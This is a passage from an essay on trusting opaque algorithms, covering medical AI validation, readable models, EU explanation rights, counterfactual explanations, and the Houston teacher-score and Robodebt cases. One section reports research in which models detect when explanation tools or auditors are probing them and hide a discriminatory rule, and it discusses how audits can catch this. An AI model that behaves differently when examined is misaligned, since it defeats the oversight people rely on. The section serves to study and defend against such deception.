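London says what to test, but not why passing tests should justify belief. One answer comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot follow the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this view to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. On their definition of computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for that:

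- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- the record of successes and failures of the techniques used;
- expert knowledge, both of the subject and of the programming.

Two models of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One simulated individual people and the other simulated whole populations linked by travel. Both predicted that the epidemic would peak at nearly the same time, although the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected. This is some evidence that the predicted timing does not depend on the quirks of either model.

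Durán and Formanek consider validation stronger evidence than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic. They also ask for reasons to believe each check is reliable. Those reasons will rest on further checks, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make a program reliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions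 that do not show in a face. He therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether the program fits what scientists know about its subject, and whether it withstands scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement does not prove that the program was wrong, but it does show that success in the United States was not enough to establish its reliability elsewhere.

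None of this evidence requires anyone to look inside the program. The account's weak point, as Durán concedes, is that it gives no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another. If a program had an excellent accuracy score but one specialist was worried about it, a hospital could not use the account to decide which to believe.

### The pneumonia model

A hospital project of the mid-1990s faced almost exactly that choice. Its researchers wanted to know whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The programs estimated each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of data they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older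 method that gives each fact about a patient a weight. (The score is the chance that a program ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.)

Another program in the project produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this, so they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than others. The program had data on asthma and survival but not on the extra care, so it linked asthma to a lower risk of death. If doctors had used it to decide on admissions, it might have kept asthmatic patients from getting the hospital care that was saving them.

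The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned this rule too, since the networks had trained on data with the same pattern, but nobody observed the rule inside them. The researchers knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults there were. For example, if pregnant women also received special care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

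Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died, with a more accurate kind of readable model. It works by addition:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each of the 46 facts about a patient has its own term, and ten pairs of facts have a joint term. A doctor can see on a graph how much each term raises or lowers the risk. If a patient has a 10 per cent risk, subtracting 1 from the total would cut the risk to about 4 per cent. A doctor who finds a term that makes no medical sense can delete it or redraw the graph.

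Asthma again wrongly appeared to protect patients. In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, probably for the same reason, and the first project had missed both. Finding these two faults is better evidence for readable models than finding the asthma rule, because nobody had been looking for them.

It is less clear that outside testing would have missed the problem, though the standard test certainly would have. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The asthmatic patients in both groups had been treated under the same system of care, so a prediction that they would survive was usually correct. Even a separate accuracy test on asthmatic patients would not have revealed the problem.

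A different outside test could have worked. A tester could have entered a patient's details twice, once with asthma and once without, and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Repeating this for all 46 facts would be quick, though testing combinations of them would soon become unmanageable. A doctor would still have to recognise the result as absurd, as would someone reading the rule. The other option was a clinical trial in which the program's advice affected admissions, but without close supervision, it might have revealed the fault only through the deaths of asthmatic patients.

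London denies that this case shows a need for readable models. He argues that the program correctly predicted who was likely to die given the usual care, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. In his slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and suitable for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

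London's explanation is right, but it also limits what he can conclude from the example of aspirin. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug, whereas the pneumonia model's accuracy test measured how well it predicted what had happened to patients when doctors were not using it. Software that has passed only that kind of accuracy test does not deserve as much trust as a well-tested drug.

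London stresses, and Caruana and colleagues acknowledge, that readable models have their own danger because people may mistake a pattern they can read for a cause. The pneumonia model shows a small jump in risk at about age 67. The jump may reflect retirement, a change of insurance or an accident of the data, and the graph cannot show which.

### Faults that an average hides

A separate accuracy test on patients with asthma would not have revealed the asthma fault. Such tests would reveal many other faults, but somebody has to know which patients to test. Suppose a program looks for a disease in scans, and 1,000 of the people scanned have it. The program detects the disease in 97 per cent of 950 of them, but in only 40 per cent of the other 50, whose scans came from an older machine.

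| Group | Sick patients | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer machine | 950 | 921.5 (97%) | 28.5 |
| Older machine | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 941.5 (about 94%) | 58.5 |

A hospital that sees only the overall figure of 94 per cent has no reason to suspect a fault. Yet the older machine accounts for about half of the missed cases but only one in twenty of the sick patients. Someone would have to think of comparing the two machines, but the comparison would make the fault obvious, since bad luck could not plausibly explain a gap that large even with only 50 patients.

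A computer could try every comparison, but this creates false alarms. The 46 facts in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs. With one test per pair, at the usual threshold where chance alone triggers an alarm one time in twenty, a faultless program would set off about 50 alarms. No search can find a group if nobody recorded the trait that defines it. Investigators can also start from the missed cases and look for what they have in common. This is promising here because half of them involve the same machine, but it may take years to discover missed cases.

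A Swedish trial of breast screening, known as MASAI, shows that the evidence for opaque software can be strong but takes a long time to collect. Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, a program scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In 2025 the team reported that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. False alarms were almost equally common in the two groups, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with the program.

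Those results could not show how many cancers each procedure had missed. To find out, the team had to wait to see how many cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings. In 2026 it reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is good evidence that the program's extra detections did not come with more missed cancers.

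London asks for this kind of trial, and the researchers could run it without anyone explaining the program's calculations. But the trial used one program and one type of mammography machine. The researchers also did not record race or ethnicity, so the results cannot show whether the program works equally well for women of every ethnic group.

A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial tested a program working with doctors, not alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

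### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision matters greatly, developers should build a model that people can read, rather than one they have to search for faults from outside. She opposes the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it.

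Her main objection is that the second model cannot be fully faithful to the first. If it were, it could simply replace the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the remaining cases, and the user does not know which those are. It may also reach the same outputs using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In the data she discusses, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a simple model could imitate COMPAS fairly well by using race, even if COMPAS never did.

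She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data are meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. One readable model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses a form with more than 130 entries. The form's length makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

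Interpreting a model's results can improve its accuracy. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data. Similarly, John Zech and his colleagues noticed that their neural network for X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's illness.

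Rudin proposes banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the rule, which requires anyone deploying an opaque model to prove that no readable model comes close to its accuracy. Rudin also suggests a milder alternative, which would require organisations selling opaque models to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

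Her critics reply that opaque models usually do perform better. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues write that developers keep the opaque model as the basis for decisions because it is typically the most accurate, as HealthExec reports. The scores that Caruana and colleagues obtained on two hospital tasks do not bear this out:

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
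|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Readable models did slightly better on the first task and nearly tied on the second. But the second task involved nearly 4,000 facts about each patient, and the best readable model had more than 4,000 terms, so nobody will study all the graphs. Caruana and colleagues show a doctor the terms that matter most for a particular patient, which helps with that patient but may leave a fault elsewhere in the model unnoticed. Neither task involved images, where neural networks have their largest advantage and where Rudin admits that "readable" is much harder to define.

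The 1990s project also shows that readable methods can be less accurate. Those available at the time did clearly worse on one set of data, and better readable methods took about two decades to arrive. If a readable tool detected two percentage points fewer of 1,000 sick patients, it would miss 20 more people. A hospital would have to weigh those missed cases against the harm from faults that only reading the tool would reveal, and it cannot know the size of that harm beforehand.

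Still, Rudin and London disagree less than their tone suggests. Her original rule applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, and he objects to giving up accuracy. They do disagree about the burden of proof. The stricter rule is nearly impossible to satisfy, because a developer can show that many attempts at a readable model failed but can hardly show that none could succeed. A duty to report how readable methods perform avoids this problem and would still expose companies that never tried readable methods.

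Rudin may also be too hard on approximate explanations. She concedes that such an explanation would have exposed the problem with the word "portable". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can make teams of doctors and software more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. An approximate explanation can be useful for finding faults even if it is not good evidence that a system has none.

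### Felder's objection

Suppose a hospital uses the scanning program from the example, and the program misses a woman's tumour. She asks why, and the hospital replies that the program detects 94 per cent of cases. This is true, but it does not explain why the program missed her tumour. It implies only that the program will miss some tumours, and the hospital could give the same reply to every patient whose tumour it missed.

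Felder (2021), in *Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem*, argues for similar reasons that London's test is necessary but not sufficient. Patients trust doctors partly because doctors are accountable, and medicine could not function without that trust. Felder therefore defends a "vanishing accountability principle", under which hospitals should not adopt AI systems that create problematic gaps in accountability, however good their statistics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), who apply computational reliabilism to medicine, similarly concede that even a trustworthy result does not settle what a doctor should do.

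The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks accuracy is enough, but it does not show that opacity causes the gap in responsibility. For nearly a century, nobody knew how aspirin worked, but the manufacturer could still answer for its purity, and the doctor for giving it to a patient with a stomach ulcer. With diagnostic software, a gap opens when the doctor says she followed the program, the hospital says it bought an approved product, and the manufacturer says the product performed as advertised. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if nobody can fairly be held responsible, but here the problem may simply be that nobody assigned the duties in advance.

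London's conditions would assign some of them. If regulators approve the program only for certain tasks and machines, the manufacturer must answer for its performance on those, and the hospital for using it on others. The woman could then ask why the hospital chose the program, whether anyone had tested it on scans from the older machine, who else looked at her scan, and what the hospital did after earlier misses. A court or medical board could check the replies against purchase records, test results and the scan itself, which another radiologist could read. If nobody had tested the program on the older machine, she would have a strong complaint, even though no one could say what the program had overlooked in her scan.

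Knowing how the program works internally might supply that last detail. It could also help engineers correct the fault and find other patients at risk before their tumours grew. But the missing test would be enough for her complaint against the hospital.

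## A customer refused a phone contract because of a credit score

The woman whose tumour the program missed would have to complain to a hospital and hope it had kept good records. European data protection law gives people a more direct claim when a computer makes a decision about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out what those people can demand.

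The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor credit risk.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it had used her data. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

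The operator had turned CK down as unable to pay €10 a month, yet the score she had received showed that her credit standing was very good. An administrative court in Vienna noticed this mismatch when she challenged the council. The court observed that a right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information and nobody could check it, and asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

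### What the company had to explain

CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. But the phone operator had made the decision to refuse her, and Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the score. The CJEU had addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, that ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise a customer might get no explanation, because the operator could say it didn't know how the score worked and the scoring company could say it hadn't made a decision.

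Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not, partly because it mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU used that preamble to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation". The court held that the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

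The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The words "actually applied" mean that a sensible account of some other method would not be enough. The judges also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a full description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data. CK can also demand the profile that the operator used, and the company must explain why that profile differed from the score it sent her.

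Trade secrets can limit the customer's claim but do not defeat it. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. She should still learn something. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the dispute then went back to the Vienna court.

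The ruling gives CK less help in detecting another false answer. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require such a list. In practice, checking falls mainly to courts and data protection authorities, which can obtain information that she cannot.

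### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reports that draft guidelines count credit scoring among them, even when a third party supplies the model.

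Under Article 86, CK would put her question to the phone operator, because the duty falls on whoever uses the system to make a decision. The article would also help if a shop assistant had refused her after looking at her score, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add little in her case. This may limit the article's practical effect, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme. Article 86 also covers only AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision systems do not count as AI, and a fixed formula that weights a few facts equally may be one of them.

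It is hard to say when Article 86 takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The postponement covers the sections of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and impose duties on the companies that make or use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*), and the Omnibus did not change it.

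On paper, then, the right has applied since August 2026. A rejected customer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies in December 2027. The lender's reading seems slightly stronger, because the article refers to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" rather than to every system listed there. Only the CJEU can settle the question.

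The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex also exempts operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin from the Act, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

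### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU's suggestion about different data closely resembles a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for someone to get a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

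A company can produce one in four steps:

1. Record the applicant's facts and the result the model gave.
2. Choose the result she wanted, such as a passing score.
3. Run altered versions of her facts through the model and find the smallest change that produces that result.
4. Tell her what the change was.

Wachter and colleagues express the search as a formula. Call her facts x, an altered version x′, the model's score for that version f(x′), and the score she needs y′. The computer looks for the x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

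λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered version misses the required score, and the second measures how far that version departs from her real facts. The weight λ controls how much a miss matters, and the computer raises it until the score is close enough. To compare changes in different units, the computer divides each change by the typical spread of that fact in the data, then adds up the results.

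Suppose a scoring company uses this rule, with income in thousands of euros and a pass mark of 50:

score = 2 × income − 5 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed four payments scores 60 − 20 = 40, so she fails. She would have scored 50 and passed if she had either earned €35,000 or missed only two payments. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and missed payments by one, the extra income counts as a change of 5/10 = 0.5 and the missed payments as a change of 2/1 = 2. The income change is smaller, so the search would return that explanation first. The company could give her both, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several.

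She can use either explanation without knowing anything about the model. The method works equally well for a large neural network, as long as someone can run the network on altered facts.

### Two rules with the same explanation

Now suppose the company deducts 10 points from applicants in her postcode and sets the pass mark at 40. She scores 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 and fails. She would score 40 and pass with either an income of €35,000 or two missed payments. The company can send her the same explanations as before, and they are still true, even though it now marks her down for where she lives.

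To tell the two rules apart, she would have to ask whether she would have passed with the same income and payment record at a different address. She would score 40 there under either rule, which would fail under the original rule, where the pass mark is 50, but pass under the postcode rule, where it would be 40. More questions about her income or payments would not help, because for anyone in her postcode the lower pass mark cancels the penalty, so the two rules give the same result for every combination of income and missed payments.

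Wachter and colleagues recognised this limit. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, they point out, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. The computer's search might have found the change of address by itself, depending on how its designer measured distance, but there is no obvious way to compare moving house with earning another €5,000. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that such choices give companies considerable power over what people learn. A well-meaning designer might exclude addresses because few people will move house to get a phone contract. That would make the advice more practical, but the applicant would not discover that she had grounds for complaint.

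The CJEU's ruling offers some protection here, because it also entitles people to know which of their data a company used. An honest company would list the postcode, which would prompt the applicant to ask about it. The example is realistic, since the expert in Vienna named date of birth, address and sex among the data behind CK's score.

### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gives a philosophical reason why a company could owe a customer an explanation even if its scores are accurate. She argues that people have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests and values to institutions that have power over them, and to pursue those interests within them. To do this, people need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and after a decision they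 need to be able to spot mistakes and hold someone to account. Vredenburgh argues that opacity seriously threatens this interest, and that institutions can provide the explanations needed to protect it without too great a burden. She concludes that people have a moral right to explanations.

Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply leave. A phone contract is a borderline case, since CK could try another operator. But that would help little if the next operator bought its scores from the same company.

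Counterfactual explanations are fairly useful to an applicant who wants to plan. She knows to reapply when she earns €35,000, but this helps only if the company keeps the same rule and her higher income doesn't change anything else in the score. If she earns more by changing jobs, she would lose points under a rule that rewards long service with one employer. The explanation about missed payments is less useful for planning because she cannot undo them.

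That explanation is useful, however, if the company has its facts wrong. Suppose her bank caused two of the four missed payments by mistake. She now knows that correcting her record would bring her score to 50, and she can contest the refusal with a bank statement.

She cannot contest the rule so easily. Each missed payment lowers her score by as many points as €2,500 of income would add, and the counterfactual doesn't explain why the rule weighs them that way. Vredenburgh thinks people are entitled both to a causal explanation of how the institution's rules led to the decision and to a justification of those rules, which she calls a normative explanation. A counterfactual gives part of the causal explanation but none of the normative one. To justify the rule, the company would have to produce evidence about who repays their debts, and perhaps defend using a postcode even if it does predict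 repayment. A map of the model's inner workings would not provide that defence.

Vredenburgh arguably asks too much of individuals. CK was still in court over a contract worth €10 a month more than five years after a judge first ruled that the company had told her too little. Most people would give up, and a regulator who tested the scores of thousands of applicants might protect them better. That is a good reason to have regulators, but individual explanations are still useful because a regulator would not know that this applicant's bank had made two mistakes. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, also argues that people must be able to use explanations to challenge decisions effectively.

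### Explanations that hide the real rule

A false explanation doesn't help anyone contest a decision. CK had reason to doubt hers because the company sent her a very good score when the operator had just refused her. If it had sent a mediocre score and a plausible reason, she would probably have believed it. The judgment does not establish that the company meant to mislead her, but researchers have shown that a company could deliberately mislead people with a false explanation.

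In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason and then gives them a different one. They show that a customer who receives one explanation cannot detect the lie, because the service can always invent a harmless rule that fits her case. Customers who pool their explanations may find contradictions, but Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that this is unlikely in realistic conditions.

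The deception can also fool experts who use standard tools. Two popular programs, LIME and SHAP, explain a model from outside by querying it with altered versions of a case, many of which are unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by training a detector to distinguish real cases from altered ones. They then built a system that used race to decide the real cases and a harmless fact to decide the others. When they tested it on data about criminal defendants, the tools often identified the harmless fact as the basis for the system's decisions. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, with software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions when it recognised an official test.

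Slack, Hilgard and two colleagues applied the idea to counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They trained models for which the usual search found that two groups of people needed equally large changes to get a better result. After a slight adjustment to the starting facts, the search found changes up to 20 times smaller for the favoured group. An auditor who compared only the ordinary explanations would conclude that the model treated both groups alike.

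These laboratory demonstrations show that an explanation tool cannot be relied on to show that a company is honest when the company controls the model and has a motive to deceive. They are not evidence that any lender has deceived anyone this way.

Defenders of such explanations reply that audits can catch the deception. Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a way to detect when a model treats an explanation tool's queries differently from real cases. An auditor can also ignore the tools and submit realistic applications in matched pairs, the test that could have exposed the pneumonia model's asthma rule. Under the postcode rule, with its pass mark of 40, three pairs would give these results:

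| Income | Missed payments | Score in another postcode | Score in the penalised postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 1 | 75 (pass) | 65 (pass) |
| €30,000 | 4 | 40 (pass) | 30 (fail) |
| €20,000 | 4 | 20 (fail) | 10 (fail) |

If the auditor sees only passes and failures, only the middle pair exposes the penalty. An audit of only very strong and very weak applicants would miss the penalty, so the auditor has to include borderline cases. He also has to think of varying the postcode, unless the model is readable enough to show the penalty.

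The audit reply is sound as long as the auditor can test the system that makes the real decisions. A company that knows an audit is coming could provide a fairer model, so the auditor should compare the results with records of past decisions or submit test applications unannounced through the ordinary website. A company could also offer technical proof that it applied one fixed rule to everyone, though the rule might still be unfair.

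An audit of thousands of applications would still not establish whether CK's own explanation was true. To check that, an expert would need the data the company held on her and the version of the model that produced the operator's assessment. He could run the model on her data to see whether it rated her a poor risk, then change her address and run it again. He could do this without understanding how the model works inside. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets helps, because the company cannot simply withhold the material from a court.

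## Two public systems that gave no proper answer: the Houston teacher scores and Robodebt

Trade secrets also kept schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, from checking the complex calculations behind scores that could get them fired. Because their employer was a public body, they could rely on the US constitution, which forbids the state to take away certain jobs without a fair procedure. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that anyone could work out on paper, but the government still made unlawful demands for money from more than 400,000 people. For years, officials gave no proper answer to the people harmed by either system.

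### The Houston scores

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began to rate its teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests, using EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) describes the method. Roughly, the program compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved it. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands.

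Suppose the standard error is 2. A teacher whose pupils fall 4.02 points short of the state average gets a score of −2.01, which is in the lowest band. A teacher whose pupils fall 3.98 points short gets −1.99, which is in the next band up. The teachers' expert told the court that there was no meaningful difference between those two scores.

The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whose scores it rated ineffective, and it judged head teachers partly on whether they met this goal. They never came close, but between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years. The district maintained that it dismissed nobody on the scores alone. Smith thought the record indicated otherwise, because the district had sent four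 teachers letters giving low scores or poor pupil progress as the reason for ending their contracts.

A teacher who doubted her score could not check it. SAS kept the code secret from both her and the district, and the district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, since it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might change their scores too. Because the scores depended on one another, a teacher could not verify her own without the data behind everyone else's.

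The union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district asked Smith to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and in May 2017 he refused on one claim, that the procedure was unfair. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. The appeal court had held that describing the laboratory's methods was not enough, because the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith held that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores. But he did not think SAS had to publish its code. He wrote that if a public agency cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, it should give up the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

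Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational way of judging anyone. He answered that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that there was fairly good evidence linking the scores to a teacher's effect on test results. The constitution therefore protected teachers much better against a miscalculated score than against a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly.

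The two sides settled before trial in October 2017, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported. The district had already stopped using EVAAS. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The local union's president said this would end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

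The Houston case is good evidence for the answerability-first thesis. The teachers won without having to understand the program, because the district could not defend its use of the scores. But no teacher learned from the settlement whether her own score had been right.

### The averaging rule

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office has figures for the whole year. Under Robodebt, the government divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight, unless she supplied better figures. If the average was higher than the earnings she had reported, the government demanded money back.

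Suppose a woman earns A$1,800 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual earnings are A$23,400, an average of A$900 a fortnight. If the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, earnings of A$900 would reduce it by A$400.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
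|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,800 | A$0 |
| Earnings under the averaging rule | A$900 | A$900 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due under the averaging rule | Not applicable | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 × 13 = A$5,200 |

She owes nothing, and the government sends her a demand for A$5,200.

The rule was also bad at measuring real overpayments. For example, suppose a man draws the same benefit all year and hides earnings of A$1,800 in each of two fortnights. He was entitled to nothing in those fortnights, so he owes A$1,100. Averaged over the year, his earnings are about A$138 a fortnight, which reduces his benefit by about A$19 a fortnight. The rule would therefore put his debt at about A$500, less than half of what he owed.

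Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He added that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

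People could dispute the average, but they might need payslips from years earlier. In 2016 parliament repealed provisions that had effectively limited the recovery of such debts to six years. In 2017 the authorities took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

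### Why the objections failed

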